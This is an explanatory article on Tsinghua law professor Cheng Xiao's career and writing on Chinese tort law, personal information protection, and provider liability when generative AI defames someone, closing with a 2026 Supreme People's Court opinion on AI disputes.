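# Cheng Xiao's career and work on tort law, personal information and AI liability

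## Education, posts and part in drafting Chinese law

Cheng Xiao (程啸; Cheng is the family name) is a professor of civil law at Tsinghua University School of Law in Beijing. Civil law here means private law, the rules on property, contracts, family and compensation that govern dealings between private people and companies. Cheng's first books were about mortgages and guarantees. Books on torts (wrongs for which one person owes another damages) soon followed, and Cheng's later work also covers personal information and artificial intelligence. A pop singer has the same name in Latin letters, so searches work better with the Chinese characters.

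People who follow AI liability will most likely come across Cheng Xiao through an article on defamation by chatbots, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (Cheng, 2026). Cheng argues that the output of a generative AI service is an act of the company that offers it, and that the company must pay damages if it was at fault. Cheng had found no earlier study devoted to the question, but this can be true only of Chinese scholarship, since Cheng also discusses Eugene Volokh's 2023 American study of AI libel. The argument rests throughout on the Civil Code, China's code of private law, in force since 2021, and is hard to follow without some idea of what the code protects and when it requires people to pay damages.

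### Training and posts

According to Tsinghua University School of Law's English profile, *CHENG Xiao* (2020), Cheng earned a bachelor's degree in law from China Youth University for Political Sciences in 1997, then a master's (2000) and a doctorate (2003) from Renmin University, which gave Cheng its outstanding dissertation award. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer who later wrote two books with Cheng, teaches at Renmin.

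The profile gives no date for Cheng's move to Tsinghua. Cheng was probably there by 2009, since the university's press published a property law textbook that year by Cheng and the Tsinghua professors Cui Jianyuan and Shen Weixing.

Cheng went to Germany on two fellowships from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, spending fifteen months at the European Legal Studies Institute in Osnabrück in 2008 and 2009 and the summer of 2012 at the Free University of Berlin. Chinese civil law borrows heavily from German law, and Cheng still reads German sources. The 2026 article, for example, discusses a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete.

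In December 2015 Cheng became a deputy head of the People's Court of Huairou District, on the northern edge of Beijing. The profile's English title for the post, "Deputy Chief Justice", overstates its rank, because district courts are the lowest of China's four tiers. Chinese courts often take law professors on secondment for a year or two, and this was probably such an arrangement, though the profile gives neither its terms nor an end date. The profile is dated December 2020 and still lists Cheng at the court "since" 2015, but the newest publication it lists is from 2017, so it is poor evidence of what Cheng was doing in 2020.

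Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, described Cheng as vice dean of Tsinghua's law school in June 2020. The current faculty list, Tsinghua University School of Law's *Professors*, lists Cheng only as a professor and names others as dean and vice dean, so Cheng has apparently left that post.

### The statutes and Cheng's part in them

China passed separate private law statutes before it had a civil code. The official explanation of the draft code, published by Chongqing Daily as *关于《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》的说明* (2020), lists four earlier attempts at a code, begun in 1954, 1962, 1979 and 2001. The first two came to nothing. During the third, the officials in charge of legislation decided to pass separate statutes as each became ready. The fourth produced a full draft, which the legislature examined once, in December 2002, before returning to separate statutes. The Property Law and the Tort Liability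 Law followed, and Cheng's profile lists a seat on a drafting committee for each.

| Statute | Adopted | In force | Cheng's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property Law | March 2007 | October 2007 | Committee member, January 2003 to April 2006 |
| Tort Liability Law | December 2009 | July 2010 | Committee member, September 2006 to January 2010 |
| General Provisions of the Civil Law | March 2017 | October 2017 | None |
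| Civil Code | May 2020 | January 2021 | None |
| Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) | August 2021 | November 2021 | None |

Cheng received a doctorate and joined the first committee in the same year, and spent more than a third of the second committee's term in Germany. Tsinghua University School of Law does not say who convened either committee. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the legislature's drafting office, prepares official bills, while groups of scholars write their own drafts, hoping to influence the official ones. A seat on a "draft committee" could mean either kind of work, and does not show that Cheng wrote any particular clause.

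There is even less evidence that Cheng helped draft the Civil Code. In August 2018 Shen Chunyao, the head of the Commission, told the legislature's standing committee that the legislature would first pass general provisions and then the remaining books (Shen, 2018, *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明*). The Commission was working on the remaining books with five bodies: the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecution office, the Ministry of Justice, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Law Society. Cheng could have contributed through the China Law Society, since he has been a director of the China Civil Law Research Association, which is linked to it, since 2012, but this falls well short of showing that he did.

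Other scholars proposed or drafted personal information laws before the PIPL, while Cheng's documented contribution is commentary. DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021) traces the involvement of Zhou Hanhua, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to a proposal for such a law more than fifteen years earlier. Zhang and Ge (2019), in *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, wrote a text for legislators to consult. Cheng (2020), in *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展*, explained the new Civil Code's rules on personal information and classed a person's interest in it as a personality interest. A book on the PIPL followed in 2021. The statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), aims both to protect people's interests in their personal information and to promote its reasonable use, and much of the later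 scholarly debate is about how to reconcile those aims.

### Personality rights

Personality rights are rights in one's own person. Wang and Xiong (2020), in *Personality Rights in China’s New Civil Code*, divide them into bodily rights (life, body, health) and rights that have no physical object, such as those to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy. People cannot sell their reputation, but the Civil Code lets them license some of what these rights protect, so an actor can allow a company to use their name or face in an advertisement.

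Chinese law took decades to recognise privacy as a right. The 1986 statute on general principles protected reputation but did not mention privacy. In 1988 the Supreme People's Court let victims of a privacy violation recover damages if the violation had also hurt their reputation. This left a gap, because publishing a true and harmless fact about someone's home life may not damage their reputation. The court recognised privacy as an interest in its own right in 2001, the Tort Liability Law listed it as a right in 2009, and the Civil Code gives it a chapter. Wang and Xiong found 89,482 published judgments containing the word "privacy" by February 2020, only twenty-six of them from before 2009. Part of that increase must come from the database, which the courts opened only in 2013.

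The code's more unusual step was to give personality rights a book of their own. Classic civil codes protect these rights mostly through tort law, which applies after the harm. Critics feared that a separate book would muddle the code's structure and even cause political disturbance. Wang and Xiong defend it by arguing that tort law handles licensing badly and gives too little weight to a person's claim to respect. Wang had campaigned for the book, so this is an advocate's argument, but the code's new injunction gives it some support. The law professor Han Qiang told Xinmin Weekly that a court can order an online falsehood stopped before anyone has proved a tort, and that the victim need only show prima facie evidence that harm is under way or likely.

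Cheng also spoke to the same magazine about the right to life, which in the code includes the dignity of life. Asked in effect whether this could allow euthanasia, Cheng answered that most countries still reject it and that the growth of palliative care in China already serves such dignity. This cautious reading uses the broad term "dignity" to support care that doctors already provide.

### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

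Once someone has suffered harm, the code has three standards for deciding whether the person responsible must pay.

*Fault liability* is the default, so the victim has to prove that the defendant acted with intent or negligence. Sun (2024), in *《民法典》第1165条第1款(过错责任一般规定)评注*, a commentary on Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, explains that there must also be harm of a kind the law compensates and a causal link both in fact and in law. Sun points out that foreseeability is considered twice, in different ways. A driver who speeds is negligent because some sort of unreasonable harm was foreseeable, but whether the driver must also pay for a bystander's heart attack depends on whether harm of that sort was foreseeable.

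*Presumed fault* still requires fault, but the defendant must pay unless they can prove they were not at fault. *Strict liability* does not require fault, so even a careful defendant must pay. *侵权责任法*, a set of course notes for examination candidates, lists falling parts of buildings and some medical injuries as cases of presumed fault, and defective products, pollution and injuries by animals as cases of strict liability.

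Fault liability and presumed fault lead to different results only when there is no good evidence of whether the defendant was at fault. If a window pane falls on a pedestrian and nobody can establish whether the owner maintained the frame, the owner pays under presumed fault, which is China's rule for such cases, but the pedestrian would get no compensation under fault liability. Courts may apply presumed fault or strict liability only where a statute provides for it, so a new kind of harm falls under fault liability until legislators decide otherwise.

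### The main books

Tsinghua University School of Law lists nine monographs by Cheng up to 2017, five on secured lending and land registration and four on torts. 侵权责任法 (*Law of Tort Liability*), a general treatise, is the most relevant here. Its second edition came out in 2015, under the old Tort Liability Law, and its third in 2021, the year the Civil Code replaced that statute. Cheng was still citing the third edition in March 2026, which suggests there was no fourth.

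Cheng's later commentary, 个人信息保护法理解与适用 (*Understanding and Applying the Personal Information Protection Law*, 2021), goes through the PIPL article by article, and 人格权研究 (*Studies on Personality Rights*, 2022) covers the same subject as the code's new book. Cheng also writes for practitioners. Tsinghua University School of Law's list of research (研究成果) includes an April 2022 piece in the judiciary's newspaper on how to apply the code when someone violates personality rights online, and another a week later in *Legal Daily* on who owns data.

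### An example of the method: joint dangerous acts

Cheng wrote articles on joint dangerous acts in 2005 and 2010. Suppose three people carelessly throw stones off a bridge, and one stone goes through a windscreen and injures the driver, who loses 90,000 yuan. Nobody can tell who threw that stone.

Under ordinary principles, the driver must prove separately against each defendant that his or her stone did the damage. The chance is one in three for each defendant, which is far too low to count as proof, so the driver loses against all three even though one of them certainly did it.

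Article 1170 of the Civil Code, which repeats a rule from the Tort Liability Law, prevents that result. If the driver can identify the thrower, the thrower pays alone. If not, all three are jointly liable, so the driver can demand the full 90,000 yuan from any one of them. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares, which are 30,000 yuan each if there is no reason to treat them differently.

If three people throw stones and one of the stones, no one knows whose, injures a driver, all three are liable, so two of them pay for an injury they did not cause. The usual justification is that each of them helped to create the danger, and that if someone has to bear the loss when the cause is uncertain, it should not be the driver. It is harder to decide when a defendant should be released, for example if a video shows that one person's stone landed in the river. A Supreme People's Court interpretation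 of 2003 released any defendant who could prove that the harm came from elsewhere. The 2009 statute mentions only the case where the actual wrongdoer is known, so on a strict reading the person in the video stays liable until someone works out which of the other two hit the car. Some of Cheng's articles came out before this change in wording and others after it.

Cheng (2025), in *连带责任的法定化与部分的连带责任*, first asks whether each person is liable at all, and only then how the liable persons share the debt. Chinese law allows joint liability only where there is a legal basis for it. Cheng uses the distinction between the two steps to argue that this basis need not be a specific article for every type of case. Once each wrongdoer's liability is established, the code's general definitions of divided and joint debts can determine the form it takes.

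This leaves room for partial joint liability, where one wrongdoer owes the whole sum and another shares the debt only up to a limit. Cheng (2024), in *我国侵权法上"相应的责任"的体系解释*, finds it in judgments on false statements in the securities market. Say investors lose 100 million yuan through a company's false accounts, and the court makes the auditor jointly liable for 10 percent. The investors can claim everything from the company and up to 10 million from the auditor, but never more than 100 million altogether. Cheng justifies the limit on the ground that people should answer for what they caused, and thinks it balances protecting victims against leaving others free to act. But if the company is bankrupt, the investors recover only a tenth of their loss. Full joint liability would have compensated them fully, but by charging an auditor who contributed little. Cheng thinks that whether the auditor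 can reclaim its payment from the company depends on the tort and on the relationship between the wrongdoers.

Cheng relies on the same rules in the article on chatbots. Treating an output as the company's own act does not make the company solely responsible for it, because the user who typed the prompt may also be at fault. A court would have to decide whether each of them is liable before dividing the damages.

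## What kind of right people have in their personal information

The Civil Code gives people a right to privacy but only "protection" for their personal information. Legislators chose the weaker word on purpose. Wang Liming and others had campaigned for a full "right to personal information", while some scholars, practitioners and government departments feared that such a right would give people near-total control over facts about themselves and hold back the data economy. In the 2020 article on the Civil Code, Cheng calls leaving out the word "right" a wise way to avoid the dispute. Cheng thinks the fear was misplaced, since no country gives people that much control, but also that the name hardly matters compared with what people can do with their interest and what happens when someone violates it.

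### Five changes in the Civil Code

Cheng finds five innovations in the code. The first is that people have a *personality interest* in their information, and the other four depend heavily on it. This interest is in the same category as reputation and privacy, rather than property such as land or shares. Cheng infers this from the code's layout, since no article states it outright. The general part mentions personal information straight after its list of personality rights, and the detailed rules are in the book on those rights.

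The code also distinguishes private information from other personal information. Private information is anything a person does not want others to know and that is of no public concern. It can include discreditable facts, such as a husband's affair, which is Cheng's example. The stricter privacy rules apply to it first. Ticking a box to accept a general privacy policy may be enough consent for the use of an email address, but on Cheng's reading a clinic that wants to pass on a diagnosis needs the patient's explicit consent to that use. A guardian cannot simply consent in the patient's place, a rule that is hard to apply to infants.

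The code also broadened the wording of earlier statutes from "collecting and using" information to "processing" it, which also includes storing, transmitting, providing and disclosing it. Anyone who does any of these is a "processor". The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, uses "processor" more narrowly, for someone who handles data on behalf of a "controller", who decides why and how to use it. China's term covers both. If a city hires a company to collect residents' details and the company leaks them, the company must pay, and the city is also liable if it chose or instructed the company carelessly.

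Individuals can inspect and copy their information, license others to use it, have errors corrected, and demand deletion when a processor breaks the law or its agreement with them. Cheng argues that the right to a copy includes *portability*, the right to move one's data to a competing service, because an electronic copy is of little use unless other systems can read it. The PIPL now provides for such transfers, on conditions that the national internet regulator sets.

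Cheng sees no need for a separate right to be forgotten, because the code already allows deletion where the use of public information harms a major interest. Ren Jiayu, who worked in education, sued the search engine Baidu over results linking Ren to a former business partner with a poor reputation. Ren lost, and Cheng agrees with the court, because the information was true, lawfully public and useful to prospective students. Cheng also approves of the European ruling that made Google remove links between a Spanish man's name and the forced auction of his property, because those links harmed his dignity and career.

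Under the code, a processor is not liable for reasonable acts within the person's consent, for reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, or for reasonable acts in the public interest or the person's own interest, such as a hospital looking up an unconscious patient's medical history.

### Why the classification matters

Cheng applies the code's ban on transferring personality rights to personal information too. Under this reading, a shopper who lets a supermarket app analyse her purchases in return for discounts has only licensed the use of her purchase history, and she can still inspect and correct the records whatever the contract says. If the history were her property, she could sell it outright and have no further say.

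The shopper can also charge for the licence. Cheng explains in *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* (2020) that Chinese law uses a single right to protect both a person's dignity and the commercial value of their name or face, whereas American law has a separate right of publicity. Cheng doubts that the shopper would earn much, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until a company pools it with other people's.

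The classification also narrows the exceptions to consent. Some scholars wanted a rule like fair use in copyright, which mainly limits an author's property rights. Cheng objects that using personal information without consent limits a personality interest, so it needs a basis in statute, a good reason and the least intrusive means that will work. Researchers can use people's information without consent only if the research serves the public interest.

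Zhou Hanhua, the early proponent of a personal information law, classifies the right as one under public law, where the main relationship is between the state and those it regulates. Cheng replies that a processor and the person concerned are equals in civil law, even if the processor is a government agency, and that public rules on data ultimately exist to protect people and their property. This means the shopper can sue the supermarket herself without waiting for a regulator. Cheng's argument is less convincing for government agencies, because police who compel people to hand over information are hardly treating them as equals.

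Cheng returned to the commercial side of personal information in *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护* (2024), when China was working out who should own data. Cheng rejects one option under discussion, which was to leave the data's whole economic value to the companies that process it, but sees no need for a new ownership right for individuals because their personality interest already covers the economic value of their data. That interest also limits any property rights companies acquire in the data they hold.

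### What counts as personal information

All these entitlements depend on whether the information is personal. The Civil Code defines personal information as information that can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other information. PIPL Article 4, as quoted in English in Zhu Zhengxi's *Dilemma and Breakthrough* (2023), covers information "related to identified or identifiable natural persons" and excludes anonymised information. Wang Liming's slides on the PIPL, *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, present the new relation test as an expansion, needed because much online data greatly affects people without directly revealing a name or telephone number.

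Cheng accepts that the concept of personal information has widened but does not want the PIPL to become a law of everything. In *个人信息范围的界定与要件判断* (2024), Cheng therefore argues that information must relate to a person *and* identify one. The wording of Article 4 supports this, since it requires the information to relate to an identifiable person. Criminal law is broader, because a 2017 judicial interpretation covers information that identifies a person *or* reflects their activities, including their movements. Liu Deliang, in *刑法侵犯个人信息犯罪及其司法解释的理解与检讨*, objects that this confuses personal information with information that merely concerns a person.

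Suppose a car manufacturer stores a car's position every ten seconds under a serial number and also has the sales records. The location log relates to the driver's movements, and the manufacturer can look up the owner, so the log is personal information on either reading.

| Data | "Or" reading | Cheng's "and" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, held with sales records | Personal | Personal |
| One trip between two shopping centres, no serial number, held by a traffic planner | Personal, because it records what a driver did | Not personal unless the planner can find out who was driving |
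| Tyre pressure, stored under the serial number | Personal, because the number leads to the owner | Depends on whether it relates to the owner |

Cheng decides whether information relates to a person by looking at its content, purpose and result, and at whether it has some causal connection with the person's interests. Tyre pressure data used only for maintenance would probably not relate to the vehicle's owner, but it probably would if an insurer used it to raise the owner's premium.

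How much the "and" excludes depends on whose ability to identify people counts. Someone with the shopping centres' camera footage could perhaps find the driver of that single trip. If every such possibility counted, nearly all location data would identify somebody and the second test would exclude very little. Cheng would therefore limit both who counts as a possible identifier and which means of identification count. Such limits can exclude too much. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *论个人信息中可识别要素的判断标准*, describe a case about unwanted text messages in which a Beijing court held that a telephone number alone does not identify its user, although the Civil Code lists telephone numbers as an example of personal information.

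Anonymised information must no longer identify anyone, and it must be impossible to restore. Deleting the serial number from a month of the car's log would not be enough, because the log would still show the car parked outside the same house every night. Cheng concedes that anonymisation cannot remove every possibility of identification. In *个人信息匿名化的理论基础与制度建构*, Zhao Jingwu (2024) suggests treating data as anonymous when restoring it would take far more skill and time than the general public would accept.

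### Ding Xiaodong's objection

Ding Xiaodong, of Renmin University, had argued two years before the code that private rights, whatever they are called, do a poor job of protecting people's personal information. Ding's *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (2018) starts from the observation that tort law works best against a single wrong by an identifiable wrongdoer. The handling of personal data rarely fits that pattern. For example, one company collects a customer's details, removes some of them and sells the rest to another, which uses them for telephone sales. Each step may be harmless alone, and the customer sees almost none of them.

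Consent is not much help either. Ding cites an American survey in which 4.5 percent of respondents said they always read privacy notices, and an estimate that reading the notice on every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. Chinese users seem no more interested in these notices, as Zhu Zhengxi reports a survey in which 50.4 percent of short-video users considered privacy agreements unimportant.

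Ding also thinks that a right against everyone would protect too much. If people needed permission to obtain any information about anyone else, ordinary gossip would be unlawful and each person would be isolated from others. According to Ding, foreign law never went that far: American statutes bind particular kinds of organisation, Germany's census judgment concerned the state, and the GDPR exempts purely household activity.

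Ding's English-language article *Personal Data Protection* (2018) lists the development of an independent personality among the reasons for protecting data, so the disagreement is about how to protect it. Ding would give people rights such as access and correction in specific settings where they face a much stronger party, as consumer law does. Consumer bodies and prosecutors could sue on behalf of many people, and regulators would make large data holders assess risks before anyone suffers harm. Gao Fuping's *个人信息保护* (2018) similarly proposes replacing individual control of personal information with "social control", because society also needs this information to know and deal with people.

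In the 2020 article, Cheng answers the charge of overprotection, citing Ding in a footnote as an example of the fear that a right would isolate people. Cheng argues that legal protection need not mean exclusive control, and that the code itself allows for news reporting, public information and the public interest. This is a good reply, but it brings Cheng closer to Ding. For most personality rights, the code requires courts to weigh the parties' occupations, the degree of fault, and the purpose and consequences of the act, which is similar to Ding's view that protection should depend on the setting.

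Cheng replies to critics of the consent rule in general. He argues that the rule does not depend on anyone reading the notice, because its main function is to give processing a lawful basis. In a dispute, the court first checks whether the processor gave proper notice and obtained consent. A processor that did neither acted unlawfully unless a statute or regulation allowed the processing. Regulators can enforce the same duty. This is a reason to keep the rule, but it does not answer Ding's complaint, since a company can satisfy the court with a clear notice that hardly anyone has read.

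The PIPL includes something from each side. Individuals can sue, but processors must also carry out impact assessments for risky uses, and prosecutors and consumer organisations can bring cases on behalf of large numbers of people.

### Damages under PIPL Article 69

Article 69 eases part of the victim's burden of proof. Under the English text in Prighter's *Chapter VII (Art. 66 - 71)*, a processor is presumed to be at fault if its processing infringes someone's interests and causes damage, so a customer doesn't have to find out how the company secured its servers. Damages are based on the victim's loss or the processor's gain, and if neither is easy to determine, the court sets a sum according to the circumstances.

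The Civil Code, however, applies ordinary fault liability to personal information, and Jiang Lihua complains in *无过错归责原则* (2022) that neither statute tells courts which rule to use. In *Distinctions Between Property Damages and Moral Damages for Personal Information Rights Infringement*, Zhu Xiaofeng sensibly applies Article 69 to processors in general and the code's rule to individuals handling information for personal or family purposes, such as a neighbour who passes on a telephone number. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), Zhu also applies presumed fault to processors when AI generates false personal information. Jiang would make processors strictly liable because they hold most of the evidence.

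When a traveller's booking details leak and an airline, a booking site and a payment company all held them, the traveller still has to prove which one leaked them, even if fault is presumed. In *民法典视角下个人信息的侵权法保护* (2020), Ruan Shenyu, then a doctoral student at Tsinghua, proposes an analogy with Article 1170, the rule for the stone-throwers on the bridge. Ruan would base liability on the loss of evidence that the companies' conduct causes, rather than on the danger of what each did. The analogy is strained because all the stone-throwers were careless, while two of the three companies may have protected the data well.

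Even successful plaintiffs recover little. In two well-known facial recognition cases, they received 1,038 yuan from a wildlife park in Hangzhou and 6,200 yuan from a property manager in Tianjin. *个人信息泄露风险损害的赔偿责任* (2024) proposes compensating people for a substantial risk of future misuse, depending on factors such as how sensitive the information is and why a third party took it. Without a change like this, few people will find it worthwhile to sue, and the private claim Cheng defends will matter less in practice than regulation.

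### Personal information in AI training

Cheng's account of public information in his 2020 articles applies to web pages that companies copy to train AI models, though the articles do not discuss AI training. A company could use the email address on a professor's homepage without asking, unless the professor refused or the use harmed a major interest. It could not rely on this exception for a leaked address, or for a post that only the professor's WeChat friends can see. *论相对公开个人信息的合理使用* (2024) criticises such readings for treating information as either fully public or not public at all, and would allow some use of information shared with a limited group, in line with what the person expected.

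Cheng's rule is hard to apply to billions of pages. The company cannot easily tell a leak from a lawful publication, and the professor cannot refuse a use that nobody has disclosed. Wang Wanqing (2026) proposes in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* that companies be required to disclose their training data so that people can object.

*生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (Zhang Xinbao, 2024) is more accommodating to developers than Cheng is. When someone has made information public, Zhang would interpret their purpose in doing so loosely enough to cover training, but would still require consent for information that is not public. Zhang would also let a developer defend itself against a claim for damages by showing that it had met the regulators' requirements. Private lawsuits would then largely enforce the regulators' standards. In Cheng's view, a processor that has followed the rules on notice and consent may still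 have acted unlawfully.

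## Whether a chatbot's output is its provider's own act

Several Chinese civil lawyers published on liability for generative AI in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Cheng's first known public comment on the subject came later, on 28 January 2026, when a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province printed Cheng's view of a court ruling. Cheng's article on chatbots and reputation followed on 15 March in the journal 财经法学 (*Law and Economy*). The article is part of a project on tort liability for AI that the National Social Science Fund, a state research funder, supports as a "key project" (grant 25AFX006). The grant number suggests the project began in 2025, and Cheng was consulting sources for the article by November of that year. Cheng plans to write separately on causation and damage.

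Cheng argues that a chatbot's answer is its provider's own act. He gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether a certain actor was punished for tax evasion, and it wrongly answers yes. Before asking whether anyone was at fault, a court has to decide whether the answer was the AI's act, the provider's act, or other people's words that the provider passed on, as a telephone company does.

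### Why the AI itself is not liable

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the harm they cause, and some Chinese scholars have argued for a limited legal personality for AI. Cheng considers two versions of the idea. The law could treat an AI like a human being, but Cheng thinks current systems don't come close to the range of human understanding, let alone have a mind. Or it could treat an AI like a company, which is a person only because the law makes it one. But an AI, unlike a company, has no assets with which to pay damages, and Cheng adds that it cannot form and declare an intention as people do.

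The comparison with human abilities gets weaker as AI systems improve. The point about property is stronger, but the law could let AI systems own property, as it already does for companies. Someone, most likely the provider, would then have to put money into the AI's account. The actor would gain nothing by suing the AI instead of the provider, and would lose out if the account ran out of money. Cheng leaves open the possibility of legal personality for AI in the future, but argues that as long as people create AI systems, or at least decide to use them, and the systems own nothing, responsibility has to fall on a person or organisation that the law already recognises.

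### The notice rule and the knowledge rule

Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code cover torts that people commit through someone else's online service. For example, a forum user might post a lie about a shopkeeper. Under the *notice rule*, a forum that neither knew nor should have known about the post is liable only if the shopkeeper complains and it fails to act in time. It is then jointly liable with the user for the additional harm. Under the *knowledge rule*, a forum that knew or should have known about the lie and did nothing is jointly liable even without a complaint. Legislators borrowed from American law here so that forums would not have to check every post.

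If these rules protected chatbot providers, the actor would usually have no claim for any false answer given before the actor found out and complained.

Cheng accepts that nearly all generative AI services are "network services", since people reach them over the internet. The code uses that term for companies that carry other people's content and for those that supply their own, but Cheng reads the two rules as protecting only the carriers. A carrier connects, transmits, stores or finds what its users provide without helping to write or edit it, whereas a chatbot's system creates the answer itself.

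### Control and legal duties

One of Cheng's two reasons for calling the answer the provider's act is that developers control what the system produces. They have workers or software label the training data, and the model learns from those labels even if they are wrong or reflect the labellers' prejudices. Developers also choose the algorithm. In a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, an "attention" mechanism scores how strongly the words in a text relate to one another and turns the scores into weights. Cheng concludes that developers set the probabilities from which every answer comes, although they do not intervene in individual answers. Each answer results from the developers' choices and the user's prompt.

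The other reason is that the law already requires providers to prevent false and harmful output. This duty comes mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the national internet regulator and six other bodies brought into force on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

| Provision | What the provider must do |
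|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 4 | Not generate false, harmful information that the law prohibits; respect other people's reputation |
| Article 7 | Take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse |
| Article 8 | Write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels |
| Article 14 | On finding illegal content, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
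| 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made media), Article 10 | Review users' inputs and the results, by machine or by hand |

The duties are the weaker of the two reasons, because a company can have a duty to keep harmful content off its service whoever wrote it. Cheng's list also includes rules on recommendation algorithms, which bind companies that rank other people's posts, and ranking posts does not make a company their author.

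The argument from control is better, but most of the evidence for it concerns developers. As Cheng notes, a provider may be running a model that another company built, because the Interim Measures count anyone who offers a generative AI service as a provider, including through a programming interface. A travel agency that rents a model chooses the model and decides what to use it for, but it did not label the model's data or choose its algorithm, so it has much less control than Cheng describes.

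### The American and European debates

Cheng compares the Chinese question with two foreign ones. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Scholars who would extend this protection to chatbots say that a model only recombines text from third parties. Eugene Volokh answers that a person who builds a libel out of copied words has still written it, and that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley think immunity depends on the system's design. In their view, a system that extracts passages from a source has a good claim to immunity, one that composes new text does not, and the outcome is uncertain for one that retrieves sources and writes its own summary.

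The EU's Digital Services Act exempts services that merely transmit, cache or host information. Some scholars argue that this exemption covers certain chatbots, either as search engines, such as the one Microsoft built into Bing, or as hosts, because they store users' prompts. Others object that the model itself supplies the content. Cheng's survey confusingly lists German writers who regard the output as the operator's own statement under the "affirmative" view, which supposedly favours the exemption. On these writers' view the exemption would not apply, so Cheng has more European support than the survey's headings suggest.

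None of this binds a Chinese court, but Cheng's argument about carriers is close to Volokh's, and Volokh's point about the victim is probably the best reason for it. The shopkeeper can still sue the person who wrote the post when a forum escapes liability, but has no such person to sue when a chatbot makes up a tax conviction in reply to an honest question.

### Xu, Yang and Xiong

Xu Wei, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, argued in 2023 against classing AI providers as content providers. As Cheng summarises the argument, AI providers have less control over output than ordinary content providers, and Chinese statutes contain so little on content providers' liability that the label would disturb the existing system for no good reason. The point about control is serious, because a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, whereas no one at an AI company reads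 an answer before the user does. Cheng concedes later in the article that providers cannot fully control what their systems generate, but treats this as a matter of fault. For Cheng, the answer is the provider's act, and the provider is liable only if it was careless. The general fault rule also fills the statutory gap that worries Xu.

They may disagree little in practice. In a 2025 article on damages, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu accepts that providers can owe compensation when they generate harmful content, but would keep the sums low because the provider is merely negligent and an answer usually reaches few people.

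Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, regards the provider as both a producer of content and the manager of a platform. As manager, it must keep the service safe, including by reviewing content. If it fails, it normally bears only *supplementary* liability: the main wrongdoer pays first, and the provider covers an appropriate part of what the victim cannot recover. The provider can usually reclaim that money from the wrongdoer. If it knew or should have known of the wrong, it is jointly liable and may owe punitive damages.

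This works well when the user is the main culprit. If someone has a chatbot write insults about a colleague and then posts them, it seems right for the user to pay first. The approach is much harder to apply to the actor's case, where the user asked an innocent question. The provider has no other wrongdoer's liability to supplement, so it must either be liable for its own act, as Cheng says, or not be liable at all.

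The most detailed case for treating providers as intermediaries comes from copyright. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong Qi, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, points out that a platform does not already have the infringing picture on its servers when a user asks for it. The user's prompt starts the process, the same prompt can give different results, and the user, rather than the platform, then shows the picture to the public. A platform that uses another company's model has taken no part in any of these stages. Xiong compares it to a search engine, which cannot know in advance what people will look for.

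Xiong also points out that American courts dealt with file sharing, online marketplaces and video sites by stretching the existing rules for storage services, and that the EU adjusted the same category when it wanted stricter duties for large platforms. A new category for AI would need a full set of liability rules while the technology is still changing fast. Xiong would keep the notice rule but adapt it. After a valid complaint, the platform would label the disputed output as possibly infringing and give users a way to contest the complaint. It would have to alter the model only if a particular prompt reliably reproduced the protected work.

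Xiong's objection to using the Interim Measures in private disputes also applies to Cheng's argument from legal duties. The Measures rest on public-law statutes about cybersecurity and data. In Xiong's view, they serve national security and the public interest, so they should not decide who is an intermediary in a private lawsuit. The Measures are also inconsistent, because Article 22 describes the provider as offering a *service*, while Article 9 gives it the responsibility of a *producer* of online content. Cheng's list of duties omits Article 9, although it comes closest of the Measures' provisions to stating Cheng's position.

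The rest of Xiong's case does not carry over well to reputation. The copyright claim depends on whether the platform made a work available to the public, but a lie can damage someone's reputation once one other person has read it. A search engine also leads to a page that somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot generates the text itself.

### The Supreme People's Court's view

Six months after Cheng's article appeared, China's highest court took a position closer to Xiong's. On 7 September 2026 it issued 24 articles on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. The court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), presents them as guidance for judges while China has no dedicated AI statute. The Opinions make fault liability the default, as Cheng argues. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that they treat physical AI products such as self-driving cars under product liability and treat generative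 AI, which mainly produces information, separately.

The Opinions depart from Cheng's position on the notice rule. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a report in the court's newspaper, judges may apply Article 1195 "by reference" when automatically generated AI content harms someone's reputation or privacy. A provider that receives a complaint and does not promptly take measures such as stopping the output is liable for the resulting harm. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), a second report in the newspaper, explains that the drafters thought torts by generative AI closely resemble ordinary online torts. The Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) reports a practical reason from Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office. Providers cannot foresee every prompt and produce far too much output to check each answer, but they can act once someone has complained.

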